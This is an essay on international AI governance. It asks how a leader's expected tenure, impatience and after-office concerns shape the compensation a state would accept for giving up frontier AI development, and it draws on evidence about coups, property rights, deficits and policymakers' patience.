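# Leaders' time in office and the price of AI restraint

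## What does it mean for a state to discount AI payoffs at its leader's rate?

AI restraint is a state's commitment to stop, limit or delay its own frontier AI development. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Researchers have proposed several versions of this commitment, mostly because they fear that very advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) combines thresholds on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) with consolidation of AI hardware, restrictions on research and international verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and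 restart it in 2040. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has no end date and would run until the conditions around AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous.

A state that accepts restraint gives up a chance at faster growth, military advantage and perhaps artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some proposals therefore include inducements. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort what states and companies could share into development resources such as computing power, access to advanced systems, and financial proceeds. They note that those sharing the benefits could require recipients to adopt common governance rules. *International Agreements on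 AI Safety* (2025) presents such sharing chiefly as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier. The incentive in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is closer to a threat, since states would join a nonproliferation regime to keep buying advanced AI chips.

Suppose a government is offered cash over several years, AI services for its hospitals and universities, and a security guarantee from a larger power in exchange for closing its frontier AI programme. If the programme continued, it might bring benefits in ten years, but the leader making the decision may be out of office in four. The question is how far that leader's time horizon determines the terms the state will accept. No government has yet taken payment to give up frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from other areas, mostly debt, property rights, treaties, environmental policy and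 nuclear bargaining.

### From tenure to a discount rate

Discounting a future payoff means valuing it less because it comes later. Someone who values 100 next year the same as 97 today discounts at about 3% a year. Economists usually compound the discount continuously, so a payoff B arriving in T years is worth B × exp(−ρT) today. ρ (rho) is the yearly rate of ordinary impatience, and exp(−x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. If ρ is 3%, a payoff of 100 ten years away is worth about 74 today.

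A leader has a second reason to mark the payoff down, which is that he or she may not be there to enjoy it. The hazard of losing office, h, is the chance per year that a leader still in power loses it. If h stays the same from year to year, the chance of still being in power after T years is

S = exp(−hT)

Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, use exactly this expression for a ruling group's survival, and keep the group's impatience as a separate number. The survival horizon, which is how long the leader expects to stay, comes out as 1/h. A hazard of 25% gives a horizon of four years. (A rate of 25% that runs continuously works out to a 22% chance of losing office within any one year, because leaders who have already fallen can't fall again.)

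Now take a leader who cares nothing for what happens after leaving office. The payoff is worth B to this leader with probability S and zero otherwise, so its expected value at time T is S × B. Discounting that for ordinary impatience gives

B × exp(−ρT) × exp(−hT) = B × exp(−(ρ + h)T)

The hazard adds to the discount rate. With ρ at 3% and h at 25%, the effective discount rate is 28% a year. A payoff loses half its value with a delay of 23 years at 3%, but with a delay of only two and a half years at 28%. A payoff of 100 ten years away, which was worth 74 at 3%, is worth 6 to this leader. On the AI Futures Project's timetable, a leader who faces the same hazard and signs in 2029 would have a 22% chance of still governing when the pause begins and a 6% chance when it ends.

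The reservation price is the smallest compensation, valued today, for which a decision-maker would accept restraint. If the only thing at stake were a programme worth 100 in ten years, someone discounting at 3% would want at least 74 today, and the leader with the four-year horizon would settle for 6. Insecure leaders aren't necessarily cheap to buy out, though, because the leader's 28% discount rate also reduces the present value of late compensation and of preventing a future catastrophe through restraint.

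The formula assumes a constant hazard h for simplicity. In practice, elections and term limits concentrate the risk of losing office at particular dates, and Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, found that an autocrat's risk of a coup falls the longer he has been in power. The hazard can also depend on the deal itself. A payment that makes the economy grow may help the leader stay in office, while a humiliating concession may make losing office more likely. Treating h as independent of the deal is reasonable as a first approximation but probably wrong for a large enough package.

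### What a leader still wants after leaving

Few leaders are wholly indifferent to what follows them. The after-office weight, θ (theta), is the share of a payoff's value that a leader still counts if it arrives after he or she has left power. It runs from 0, for the leader just described, to 1, for one who doesn't mind who is in charge when the gains come in. The leader now gets full value with probability S and the fraction θ with probability 1 − S, so the payoff is worth

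B × exp(−ρT) × [S + θ(1 − S)]

Setting θ to 0 brings back the earlier rule. Setting it to 1 makes the hazard vanish, and the leader discounts like anyone else. With ρ at 3% and h at 25%, a payoff of 100 has the following values today:

| Years until the payoff | Chance of still being in power | θ = 0 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 76 | 80 | 86 | 97 |
| 5 | 29% | 25 | 37 | 55 | 86 |
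| 10 | 8% | 6 | 20 | 40 | 74 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.4 | 11 | 28 | 55 |

Even a small θ matters a great deal for distant payoffs. A leader who keeps a fifth of the value after leaving office puts the ten-year payoff at 20, three times what the indifferent leader would. At twenty years the leader is almost certain to be gone, so the payoff's value depends almost entirely on θ. If neither leader cares about life after office, one whose hazard is 10% values the twenty-year payoff about twenty times as highly as one whose hazard is 25%, but if both have a θ of 0.2, the ratio drops to one and a half. So if AGI is far off, knowing how secure a leader is in office may be less useful for estimating the reservation price than knowing what the leader hopes to leave behind.

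Economists have already used this arithmetic to explain government borrowing. Standard models of debt in emerging economies fit the facts only if the government is very impatient, with a discount factor (the number that multiplies next quarter's payoff) below 0.95. That amounts to a rate above 20% a year, which looks implausible as a description of how citizens feel about the future. Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2017), in *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk*, trace the impatience to politicians instead. In their model a leader diverts a sliver of public spending to private use and loses that benefit on leaving office, keeping only a fraction ζ (zeta) of the in-office value of public spending. When an election comes with probability π each quarter and the incumbent has an even chance of winning it, the leader multiplies next quarter's payoff by the citizens'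 discount factor and then by

(1 − π/2) + ζ(π/2)

This is the bracket in the formula above, with 1 − π/2 as the chance of staying and ζ in place of θ. If ζ equals 1, even a leader who expects to lose discounts exactly as the citizens do. Their model differs only in that an ousted politician can return to office.

Several things can raise θ above zero. A leader may want a place in the history books, or belong to a party that expects to govern again. Family can also raise θ, and for most of history it was the usual reason. Wealth can too, because a ruler who owns companies will want courts to protect them once someone else controls the police.

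Polishchuk and Syunyaev build their theory on that last motive. They imagine two elite groups that alternate in power. The group in office decides how much of everyone's income from assets the state will leave alone, but its decision takes effect only after a delay, by which time the other group may be governing. A ruling group that is certain to stay takes everything, however rich it is, because it will never need the protection. A group with no assets also takes everything. A group with both some wealth and some chance of losing power starts to protect property. It chooses full protection once its share of the country's wealth and its chance of being out of power when the rule takes effect add up to one. In another version they discuss, fear has a similar effect, because if a ruler breaks the rules, his successors deny him the protection he denied others.

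In this setting a higher hazard makes a ruler take more care of the future. The simple formula can't produce that result, because it gives each leader one fixed θ and treats the payoff as the same whoever governs. In practice θ probably varies with the kind of payoff. A leader whose family holds shares in the national AI company might count most of the profits it makes after he leaves office, but very little of a general rise in living standards that he expects to watch from exile. This is an inference, since nobody has measured it for AI. The payoff may also depend on who governs. Polishchuk and Syunyaev cite work by Bourguignon and Verdier in which rulers who expect to lose power hold back from building the state's capacity to tax, because a successor could use it against them. A powerful AI system in a rival's hands looks like a similar capacity. For a leader who sees it that way, the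 payoff after office is a loss, which no θ between 0 and 1 can describe.

### Bandits who stay and bandits who move on

The best-known argument that rulers' time horizons shape what states do comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). The paper starts with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily, but he also fought bandits unusually hard and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits came only occasionally.

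Olson argued that a roving bandit takes whatever he finds, because anything he leaves behind will go to the next one. People under that threat have little reason to produce. A stationary bandit, who settles down and monopolises the theft, does better by taking only part of what people earn, so that they keep earning. He also gains from providing order and other public goods. If a third of any increase in national income reaches him as tax, he will keep spending on these goods until the last dollar spent raises national income by only three dollars. He still sets taxes at whatever level brings in the most revenue, but he has a stake in what people produce next year.

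An autocrat has that stake only for as long as he expects to rule. Olson argued that an autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. With a short enough horizon, he has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one.

Suppose a ruler can strip a factory and sell the parts for 100, or leave it alone and collect 10 a year in tax for as long as he rules. Under the discounting formula, that tax income is worth 10/(ρ + h) today. If ρ is 3% and he is in no danger of losing office, it is worth 333, and he leaves the factory standing. If h is 25%, it is worth 36, and he strips it. The switch comes when h reaches 7%, a survival horizon of about fourteen years. Olson thought subjects had long understood this and had good reason to be sincere when they wished the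 king a long life. A king who cared about his dynasty was better still, because his planning horizon ran past his own death, which is the effect θ represents. *To invest or insure?* applies the same logic to foreign aid, arguing that dictators with short horizons forgo public investment and spend on repression, on paying off opponents and on securing personal wealth.

Restraint means something different in the AI bargain than it does in Olson's argument, where a far-sighted ruler shows restraint by not seizing assets. In the AI bargain the asset is the frontier programme, and closing it for cash today is the closest equivalent to seizing it. On that reading, an insecure leader should be readier to sign than a secure one, who should bargain harder, provided the money comes soon. Concern about catastrophe has the opposite effect, since a leader who expects to be around for the disaster has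 more reason to want it prevented. We can't tell from Olson's argument which effect is larger.

A short horizon also does not always lead to grabbing. In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model, a leader who is likely to lose the next election borrows more but is less inclined to default on the country's existing debt. Default immediately reduces revenue and shuts the country out of credit markets, while the relief comes later. In general, insecure leaders lean towards the option with earlier benefits and later harms.

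### Impatience, tenure and wanting the thing at all

People often say that a leader "has a short time horizon" when they could mean any of three things. The first is impatience, ρ in the formula, which is a preference for getting things sooner that would remain even if the leader were sure of ruling for life. Present bias, which puts extra weight on the present, is a special form of impatience. The second is expected tenure, which h measures. The third is how much the leader values the goal, which is B.

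All of these can produce the same behaviour. A leader with a 25% hazard would give up a payoff of 100 in ten years for 6 today. A perfectly secure leader who discounts at 28% out of impatience would accept the same 6, and so would a patient, secure leader who thinks AGI is mostly hype and puts the eventual payoff at 8. A negotiator who saw only that the offer was accepted could not tell these leaders apart, yet they would respond differently to later events. A landslide victory would raise the minimum the first leader would accept, but would not change it for the other two. A startling demonstration of the technology would raise the minimum most for the sceptic.

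Critics of Olson have challenged the last of the three. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of his argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not, though both ruled for decades. A long horizon gives a ruler reason to protect his country's future income only if he wants income. Olson himself wrote that the main social costs of autocrats come from their desire for military power, prestige and larger domains, far more than from palaces. A leader who wants military dominance may value frontier AI for reasons that have little to do with economic forecasts, and his reservation price could be enormous at any discount rate.

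### A state is not its leader

The main objection to this approach is that parties, armies, officials, courts and voters also have a say in what a government gives away, and many of them expect to be around long after the leader has gone. Olson provided much of the support for this objection. He conceded that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat. Yet citizens of secure democracies sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, because they count on the courts to enforce them whoever wins the next election. A state can evidently keep long-term commitments even when each of its leaders is in office only briefly.

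Clague, Olson and colleagues turned this into a testable hypothesis. They proposed that in autocracies, the security of property and contracts depends mainly on the time horizon of the individual ruler, or occasionally of a ruling clique, while in democracies it depends on whether the democratic system will last. If AI bargains work the same way, which is an open question, the leader's discount rate would be a fair guide to how autocracies discount AI payoffs but a poor guide to how democracies do.

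Autocrats also depend on other people, though. Clague and colleagues point out that each officer obeys the ruler because he expects the others to. Political scientists call the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power the winning coalition, and anyone who can block a change from the status quo a veto player. These people have their own reservation prices. If the leader would close the AI programme for 6, but the generals want 74 because they expect their army to be using the technology in ten years, then paying only the leader won't close it. The deal has to pay enough to satisfy everyone who can block it, and the most insecure of them may have little effect on the total.

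A reasonable objection is that armies and ministries last, but the people who speak for them come and go. A general has a retirement date and a minister can lose the job in a reshuffle, often sooner than the head of government leaves office. Moving the decision from the leader to the institutions may only replace one hazard of leaving office with several, unless something inside the institution (a promotion system, a pension, loyalty to the service) makes its members care about what happens after they leave, which is θ at the level of the organisation.

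The claim that a state discounts AI payoffs at its leader's rate is a hypothesis that could be partly true, and it can be tested on other bargains. The test needs cases where the country and the offer stay the same and only the leader's prospects change, such as through a sudden illness or a lost majority. If the state discounts at the leader's rate, the terms it will accept should also change, and by more where fewer people can block the decision. If the terms don't change, either the leader has a θ close to 1 or somebody else is setting them.

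## How long do leaders last, and do those who expect to last plan further ahead?

A negotiator estimating h for the leader across the table would probably start with how long leaders usually last. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza presented a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. They tried to identify the person who actually held power, who did not always hold the title. For instance, they count Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, when he was not formally president.

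The average leader in Archigos stayed for 1,523 days, a little over four years. The median was 729 days, about two years. The average is higher because a minority of leaders served for a very long time. The shortest-serving 5% lasted less than three weeks, and the longest-serving 5% more than 16 years. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, uses newer data on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019 and also puts average tenure at around four years.

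### From years in office to yearly hazards

If the hazard h were constant, average tenure would be 1/h years, so an average of 4.2 years would imply a hazard of 24% a year. Half of all leaders would have left after 0.69/h years, so a median of two years would imply 35%. The two figures disagree because the hazard isn't constant. At a steady 24%, the 5% of leaders with the shortest tenures would last up to eleven weeks, and the 5% with the longest would last at least about twelve and a half years. The actual cutoffs are three weeks and sixteen years. More leaders lose office early than a constant hazard predicts, and those who get through the early period last longer.

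Autocrats stay in office longer than democratic leaders. One of the samples that Clague and colleagues used, from 1969 to 1990, contains 174 autocrats over 1,082 country-years (one country observed for one year) and 248 democratic leaders over 895. The average is 6.2 years per autocrat and 3.6 per democratic leader. Some of these leaders were still in office when the sample ended, so the hazards in the table below are upper limits for these two groups. The last column assumes ordinary impatience of 3% and a leader who does not care what happens after leaving office.

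| Leaders | Years in office | Implied hazard per year | Value today of 100 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1875–2004, average | 4.2 | 24% | 7 |
| All, 1875–2004, median | 2.0 | 35% | 2 |
| Autocrats, 1969–1990 | 6.2 | 16% | 15 |
| Democratic leaders, 1969–1990 | 3.6 | 28% | 5 |

These averages probably understate how long a negotiator's counterpart will last. Each leader counts once, whether they governed for three weeks or thirty years, but a leader who governs for thirty years is far more likely to be in office on any given day. Even with a constant hazard of 24% a year, leaders in power on a randomly chosen day would serve an average of 8.3 years in total, with 4.2 years remaining. The real distribution has a longer tail, so the average time remaining is probably longer.

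### Why the hazard changes over a leader's time in power

Autocrats are most likely to face a coup attempt early in their rule. Clague and colleagues calculated how often autocrats faced attempts, failed or successful, between 1948 and 1982. The rate was 32% in the first year in power, 20% in the second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. A new autocrat therefore had only a slightly better than even chance of getting through two years without an attempt. Many attempts fail, so the risk of losing power to a coup was lower, although autocrats can also lose power in other ways.

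Clague and colleagues attribute the decline to consolidation, because each year in which officers obey makes them surer that the others will keep obeying. They also discuss another possible explanation, which is that unskilled rulers fall sooner. If half of new autocrats are skilled and face a 10% chance of falling each year, while the other half are unskilled and face 40%, the average risk in the first year is 25%. By the sixth year most of the unskilled rulers have fallen, and the average risk among those left is about 13%, even though no individual ruler has become safer.

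Under both explanations, a ruler who has held power for ten years has, on average, a longer horizon than a newcomer. They differ on whether an individual ruler's horizon changes over time. If consolidation is at work, his effective discount rate falls as he secures his position, so he values a distant AGI payoff more in his eighth year than in his first. If selection explains the whole difference, his rate was the same from the start, and outsiders have only gradually learned what it is.

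With term limits, the hazard is instead very low for years and then jumps on a known date. A president who is sure to serve exactly four more years and a leader who faces a constant hazard of 25% both have an expected horizon of four years. If both have impatience of 3% and don't care what happens after they leave office, the president values a payoff of 100 in three years at 91, and the other leader values it at 43. If the payoff comes in five years, it is worth nothing to the president and 25 to the other leader, who may still be in office. So two leaders with the same expected horizon can value the same offer very differently, and which of them values it more depends on whether the money arrives before or after the fixed date.

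A government may still plan beyond the date its leader must leave office, though. Clague and colleagues point to Mexico in the heyday of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), when a president could expect only one six-year term but the party establishment looked much further ahead.

Leaders' fates after office also vary. According to Goemans and colleagues, about 75% of leaders suffer no punishment in the year after they lose power. Of those whom domestic opponents remove irregularly, such as by a coup, only about 20% escape punishment, and 43% go into exile. Leaders who came to power irregularly are more than three times as likely as other leaders to lose it irregularly. By contrast, Dutch prime minister Wim Kok resigned over the Srebrenica massacre and later took well-paid seats on company boards.

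The discounting formula treats losing office as losing a share of one payoff. A leader who expects prison or exile would lose much more, so a bargain's effect on h, even if slight, could matter more to him than the value of the AI programme. Goemans and colleagues suggest that researchers have struggled to show that leaders in domestic trouble turn to foreign conflict partly because most studies assumed that losing office was the worst that could happen to a leader. Continuing a risky conflict makes most sense for leaders who fear something worse.

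### Long-serving autocrats and property rights

Leaders' time in office matters here only if their expectations of staying affect what they do. Clague and colleagues ran the best-known test of this, based on Olson's theory that a ruler who expects to stay has more reason to leave his subjects' assets alone. They couldn't observe how long each autocrat expected to last, so they used the number of years he had already served instead.

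They collected six measures of how secure property and contracts were. Two were risk indices built from ratings that private firms sell to foreign investors, and a third was a credit rating based on bankers' views of how likely the government was to default. The other three were currency depreciation, the black-market premium on foreign exchange and "contract-intensive money", their term for the share of a country's money that people hold in forms other than cash outside banks. People who doubt that banks or the government will honour their deposits tend to prefer cash, so a high share suggests that people trust contracts.

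When Clague and colleagues compared autocrats with one another, allowing for national income and the date, those who had served longer did better on all six measures. The link was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) on three. But an underlying cause could give some countries both unstable leadership and weak property rights, so the researchers also compared each country with itself in different years. In that comparison, the link was significant on five of the six measures.

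The effects are modest. Within a country, an increase in a leader's time in power from two years to ten was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in contract-intensive money, and with gains of 0.8 points on one investor index (maximum 50) and 0.9 on the other (maximum 16). In the comparison between autocrats, the estimated credit rating of a country with an income of $2,500 a head is 38 out of 100 under a ruler in his second year and 42 under one in his tenth. Doubling the country's income would raise the rating by about 12 points.

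Good policy could also be keeping autocrats in power, since a growing economy makes coups less likely. Clague and colleagues thought any bias probably weakened the link between long tenure and secure property, because an insecure autocrat may survive by seizing assets to pay his soldiers. They also argued that if good policy were causing long tenure, the link should be at least as strong for democratic leaders, whose survival depends more directly on pleasing voters. But within countries, the link was significant for democratic leaders on only one of the six measures.

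Their more direct checks are less convincing. They tested whether an autocrat's tenure in the following year explained property rights better than his tenure in the previous year, as it should if policy affected tenure rather than the reverse. It didn't, but tenure next year is nearly always this year's plus one, so the two are hard to tell apart. They also tried to isolate the part of tenure that policy couldn't have caused, using the autocrat's age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted, but these predicted tenure poorly. Only two of the six results were significant, and one of those, for contract-intensive money, had the wrong sign.

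Capable rulers might both last longer and govern better, which would also explain the pattern. To check this, Clague and colleagues controlled for each autocrat's eventual total time in power, as a stand-in for skill. Years served so far still had the expected sign on five of the six measures, and eventual total time was never statistically significant. But the estimated effect of years served so far on credit ratings fell by almost half and was no longer significant.

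Several of these measures also partly reflect expectations about stability. Investors and depositors care whether a government will still be there next year, so a ruler who has survived for fifteen years may get better ratings because his survival reassures them, even if he hasn't changed any policy. Together, the results make it fairly likely that secure autocrats treat property somewhat better, but they don't provide a usable discount rate.

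Clague and colleagues also measured how long the ruling group, such as a party, royal family or revolutionary council, had been in power. They counted its tenure as continuing through peaceful handovers within the group, which made up about 30% of transfers. Within countries, the group's tenure had a larger estimated effect than the leader's own on five of the six measures, including credit ratings, where the effect was about three times as large. One would expect this if autocrats with a party or family to succeed them put a weight well above zero on what happens after they leave office. If AI restraint works in the same way, which nobody has tested, a negotiator dealing with such a ruler would learn more from the group's prospects than from the ruler's own.

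### Why leaders who stay may provide less

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Melnick and colleagues found that public goods decline the longer a leader stays in office, which they explain by changes in the leader's supporters. A new leader has to accept help from whoever offers it, before she knows which of them she likes and trusts. As she finds out, she replaces the ones she doesn't want. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers on taking power in 1959, and six of them had gone by the end of 1960.

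The mathematics is simple. Let a be the share of the original coalition that the leader would want to keep, and let q be the chance in each period that she identifies any given unwanted member. After t periods, the share of wanted members is

a / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^t]

and a supporter's risk of removal is q multiplied by the share who are still unwanted. If a is one half and q is 30%, the risk is 15% at the start and 4% after five periods.

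A supporter who may be purged next year puts little value on favours in later years, so the leader has to reward him generously now. Once the purges slow down, supporters expect a long stream of benefits and will stay loyal for less. They are also more willing to put down a revolt, so the leader can spend less on keeping the public content. In the model, both democratic and autocratic leaders go through this cycle.

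Melnick and colleagues tested the theory on about 6,900 country-years, comparing each country with itself over time and controlling for the size of the winning coalition. Between a leader's first and tenth year, their overall measure of benefits fell by 13% of a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). Public goods fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation and freedom of assembly by about a fifth. Doubling the size of the winning coalition from 0.4 to 0.8 on their scale had a much larger effect on overall benefits, about one standard deviation. When they compared only years under the same leader, the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained statistically significant, while the others were in the same direction but no longer significant.

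This doesn't necessarily contradict the property rights result. An autocrat who feels safe has good reason to protect businesses he'll be taxing for years, but little reason to provide services to people who can't remove him. Also, the study's main measure of public goods is whether people get public services regardless of their political group, not how much a government invests in the future. Health and education spending come closer to measuring that investment, and their decline with tenure was not statistically significant. So the study gives no evidence that leaders spend more on the long term as they become established, and only weak evidence that they spend less.

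The theory doesn't imply that established leaders are impatient, either. In the model, the leader maximises her own payoff one period at a time, and only her supporters look ahead. Extending this to AI bargains is speculative, but the generals and ministers whose support a deal requires are probably most at risk of losing their jobs just after a new leader arrives, when the leader's own position is also weakest.

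### Deficits before a likely defeat

Borrowing is more like the AI bargain than property rights are, because a government that borrows gets money now and leaves at least part of the cost to later governments. *Fiscal Deficits and Executive Planning Horizons* (Seiferling) examines whether governments run larger deficits when they expect to lose power, using data on 79 countries from 1980 to 2012.

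Deficits can also affect elections. A government may win because it spends freely, so its chance of losing depends partly on its budget. To address this problem, Seiferling estimated the chance of losing from how far votes had swung at past elections and how large a lead the governing party held in parliament, and set it at zero for single-party countries. He then compared each country with itself over time, allowing for growth, unemployment, inflation, interest rates, the number of parties in government and other factors.

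Governments certain to lose office ran deficits 0.64% to 1.05% of GDP larger than governments certain to stay. A balanced-budget rule was associated with an improvement of about 0.75% of GDP, which is similar in size to that difference. An earlier study by Debrun and Kumar, which Seiferling reviews, found a similar gap in 18 European Union countries between 1990 and 2004, where the least stable governments had budget balances about 1% of GDP worse than the most stable.

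Seiferling's other estimates cast doubt on this result. For 21 of the countries, he had a more detailed measure of the chance of losing, based on individual electoral districts, which gave an estimate of 0.64% of GDP with a standard error of 0.74, indistinguishable from zero. His simpler measure gave mixed results for the same 21 countries. The two measures correlated at only 0.28, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what governments expected.

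It is also unclear whether short horizons are the cause. Governments that borrow because they don't expect to be around for the repayments should run their largest deficits when defeat is certain, while those that borrow to win votes should do so when the election is close. Seiferling also fitted a curve that allows for both possibilities. On one version of his measure, deficits peaked when the chance of losing was about 48%, where they were about 0.7% of GDP larger than for a secure government. On the same curve, a government certain to lose borrowed no more than one certain to stay, although discounting predicts it would borrow more. He found the straight-line version somewhat more robust. But his estimates of the chance of losing are concentrated near zero, so both versions rely on relatively few cases of near-certain defeat.

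Some governments may borrow because they care a great deal about what happens after they leave office. In a theory by Persson and Svensson, a conservative government that expects a left-wing successor runs up debt so that the successor has less to spend. Seiferling's results fit this theory: right-wing governments had balances 0.73% of GDP better than centrist ones, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared when the main opposition was on the left. A leader who expected a rival to inherit a frontier AI programme might agree to give it up for the same reason. This would look like impatience to an outsider, even though the leader was acting out of concern for the future.

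With term limits, there is no need to estimate a leader's chances of staying in office, because the law sets the date of departure. Seiferling cites work by Besley and Case on American state governors between 1950 and 1986. Governors who could not run again spent about $15 more per person, but their sales taxes were also $7 to $8 higher and their income taxes $9 higher, so they were not obviously leaving their successors to pay for the spending. It seems at least as likely that they had stopped worrying about what voters thought of taxes. Term limits are generally hard to use for studying how far ahead leaders plan, because a leader who can't run again has both less time left and less reason to please voters.

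### Measuring patience directly

In all these studies, researchers infer a leader's time horizon from tenure or election prospects, so they cannot separate the hazard h from ordinary impatience ρ. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor measured something much closer to ρ. They recruited 95 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and senior business executives, with an average of 22 years' experience. Each made twenty choices between $100 paid within thirty days and a larger amount paid within sixty. The researchers counted those who chose to wait more often as more patient.

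An extra month barely changes anyone's career prospects, so the hazard of losing office has little effect on these choices. Yet someone who insists on $102 for waiting the extra thirty days is discounting at about 24% a year, as much as the average hazard in Archigos. Neither payment is immediate, so the task isn't designed to detect present bias. Choices about a few dollars also may not predict how someone would weigh national benefits ten years away.

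The group was more patient on average than the students and members of the public in earlier studies, but its members varied widely, with clusters at both extremes. This variation makes it hard to justify using the same ρ for every leader, such as the 3% in the examples here. Two presidents with identical job security could have very different effective discount rates, and the terms of a deal would then depend partly on which of them was in office.

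Hafner-Burton and colleagues then asked the same people about a hypothetical trade agreement. Half were told that it had a mechanism to punish countries that broke the rules, and half that it had none. At first, 61 of the 95 put their chance of signing above 60%. After learning that their own country had a 50% chance of failing to comply, only 36 did. The chance of signing fell by an average of 15 percentage points. The drop was almost the same with or without the punishment mechanism, but it was an estimated 11 points or so larger for the most patient people than for the least patient.

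Hafner-Burton and colleagues think that patient people worry more about damage to their country's reputation and about retaliation, both of which take years to play out. The result held up when they allowed for attitudes to risk, but they did not assign patience at random, so something else about patient people could explain it. The finding suggests that patience has mixed effects on a leader's willingness to sign an AI restraint agreement. A patient leader would care more about preventing a distant catastrophe, but would also be more reluctant to make a promise that the country might break. In a separate study, *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues found that patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with more countries.

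Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave similar decision tasks to serving elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found that they discount the future differently from other people. Two other findings may matter as much for AI. The politicians were more inclined than non-politicians to continue a project after sinking money into it, and more attached to whichever policy they saw as the status quo. A leader who has spent heavily on a frontier AI programme might therefore demand more to close it, for reasons unrelated to how they value the future. This is an extrapolation, since none of the tasks involved AI.

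*Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) comes closest to directly testing whether elections make politicians short-sighted. It reports a survey of more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada over three years. The researchers asked each to imagine a major bridge in very poor condition. A quick repair would be finished within months and extend the bridge's life by ten years. A new bridge would last at least sixty years but take five to build, with serious congestion in the meantime. Municipal elections fall on different dates in different provinces, and many politicians answered in more than one year, so the researchers could compare politicians who were close to an election with those who were not.

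They found no evidence that an approaching election made politicians less likely to choose the new bridge. It is easy to be far-sighted when the bridge is imaginary, and a popular councillor may be in little danger of losing, so a councillor close to an election doesn't necessarily have a high h. Even so, the result counts against the common assumption that democratic politicians stop thinking about the long term as election day approaches.

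The politicians did become less willing to choose the new bridge when the question described worse disruption during construction. Their beliefs about voters also strongly predicted their choices. About 48% thought voters focused on the short term and 35% thought they focused on the long term, and the second group was significantly more willing to choose the new bridge. This may mean that h depends partly on the decision itself, because a politician who thinks voters punish short-term pain expects the new bridge to put their job at risk. An elected leader's beliefs about how voters would judge an AI restraint deal could therefore matter more than how many months are left before the next election.

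## Do democracies and autocracies discount a distant AGI payoff differently?

If states discounted future payoffs at their leaders' rates, autocracies would be more patient than democracies, because autocrats stay in office longer. If leaders don't care what happens after they leave office, a payoff of 100 in ten years is worth 15 to an autocrat and 5 to a democratic leader, at average tenures.

No study has measured how any kind of regime discounts a distant AGI payoff, but evidence from other long-term commitments gives several reasons to doubt that democracies and autocracies differ in this way.

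### The case that autocracies look further ahead

Autocrats also face no real elections, so they can impose a burden now for a benefit in fifteen years without giving their opponents a campaign issue. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts China, which works through five-year plans and is rapidly building solar and wind power, with the United States, which withdrew from international agreements immediately after the elections of 2016 and 2024. The paper notes that this contrast leads some people to wonder whether democracies are at a disadvantage on long-term problems.

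Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects that by 2035 America's allies may no longer believe that any US foreign policy will last more than four years, whichever party is in power (Jia 2026, *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*). During the Biden administration, they treated Donald Trump's first term as an exception. After his re-election, they learned that such a leader could return at any time, and Yan argues that the American political system has no mechanism to prevent it. He thinks every country, including those on bad terms with China, will be able to see that China's foreign policy is more continuous than America's.

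Yan is describing what other governments will believe, which is different from how heavily the United States discounts the future. But those beliefs would affect an AI bargain directly. If Washington offered a country ten equal yearly payments for AI restraint, a government that shared Yan's view would count on only four of them. (Whether agreements really do lapse when leaders change is a separate question.)

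This is a forecast by one scholar, who scored his own previous set of predictions as 82.3% accurate. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so the continuity Yan describes comes at least partly from one man staying in office. A reader of Jia's translation commented that Yan discusses who might govern the United States in 2035 but not who might govern China, although some people in Washington think Xi plans to retire around then.

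### What outlasts a leader in a democracy

A democratic leader usually has to work within inherited laws and agreements, which are slow to change. According to research that Campos and colleagues review, 81% of the climate measures the European Union adopted since 1992 are still in force, even though the governments behind them have changed many times. Courts can add to this continuity. The Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions by 25% by 2020, and a new government couldn't drop the obligation. It could still look for an easier way to comply, and the Netherlands met part of the target with foreign carbon credits.

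Courts don't always favour the long-term policy. In the United States, generous rules on who may sue help environmental groups, but they also help industries challenge ambitious regulation. An AI company could presumably use them to fight a law that closed its frontier programme.

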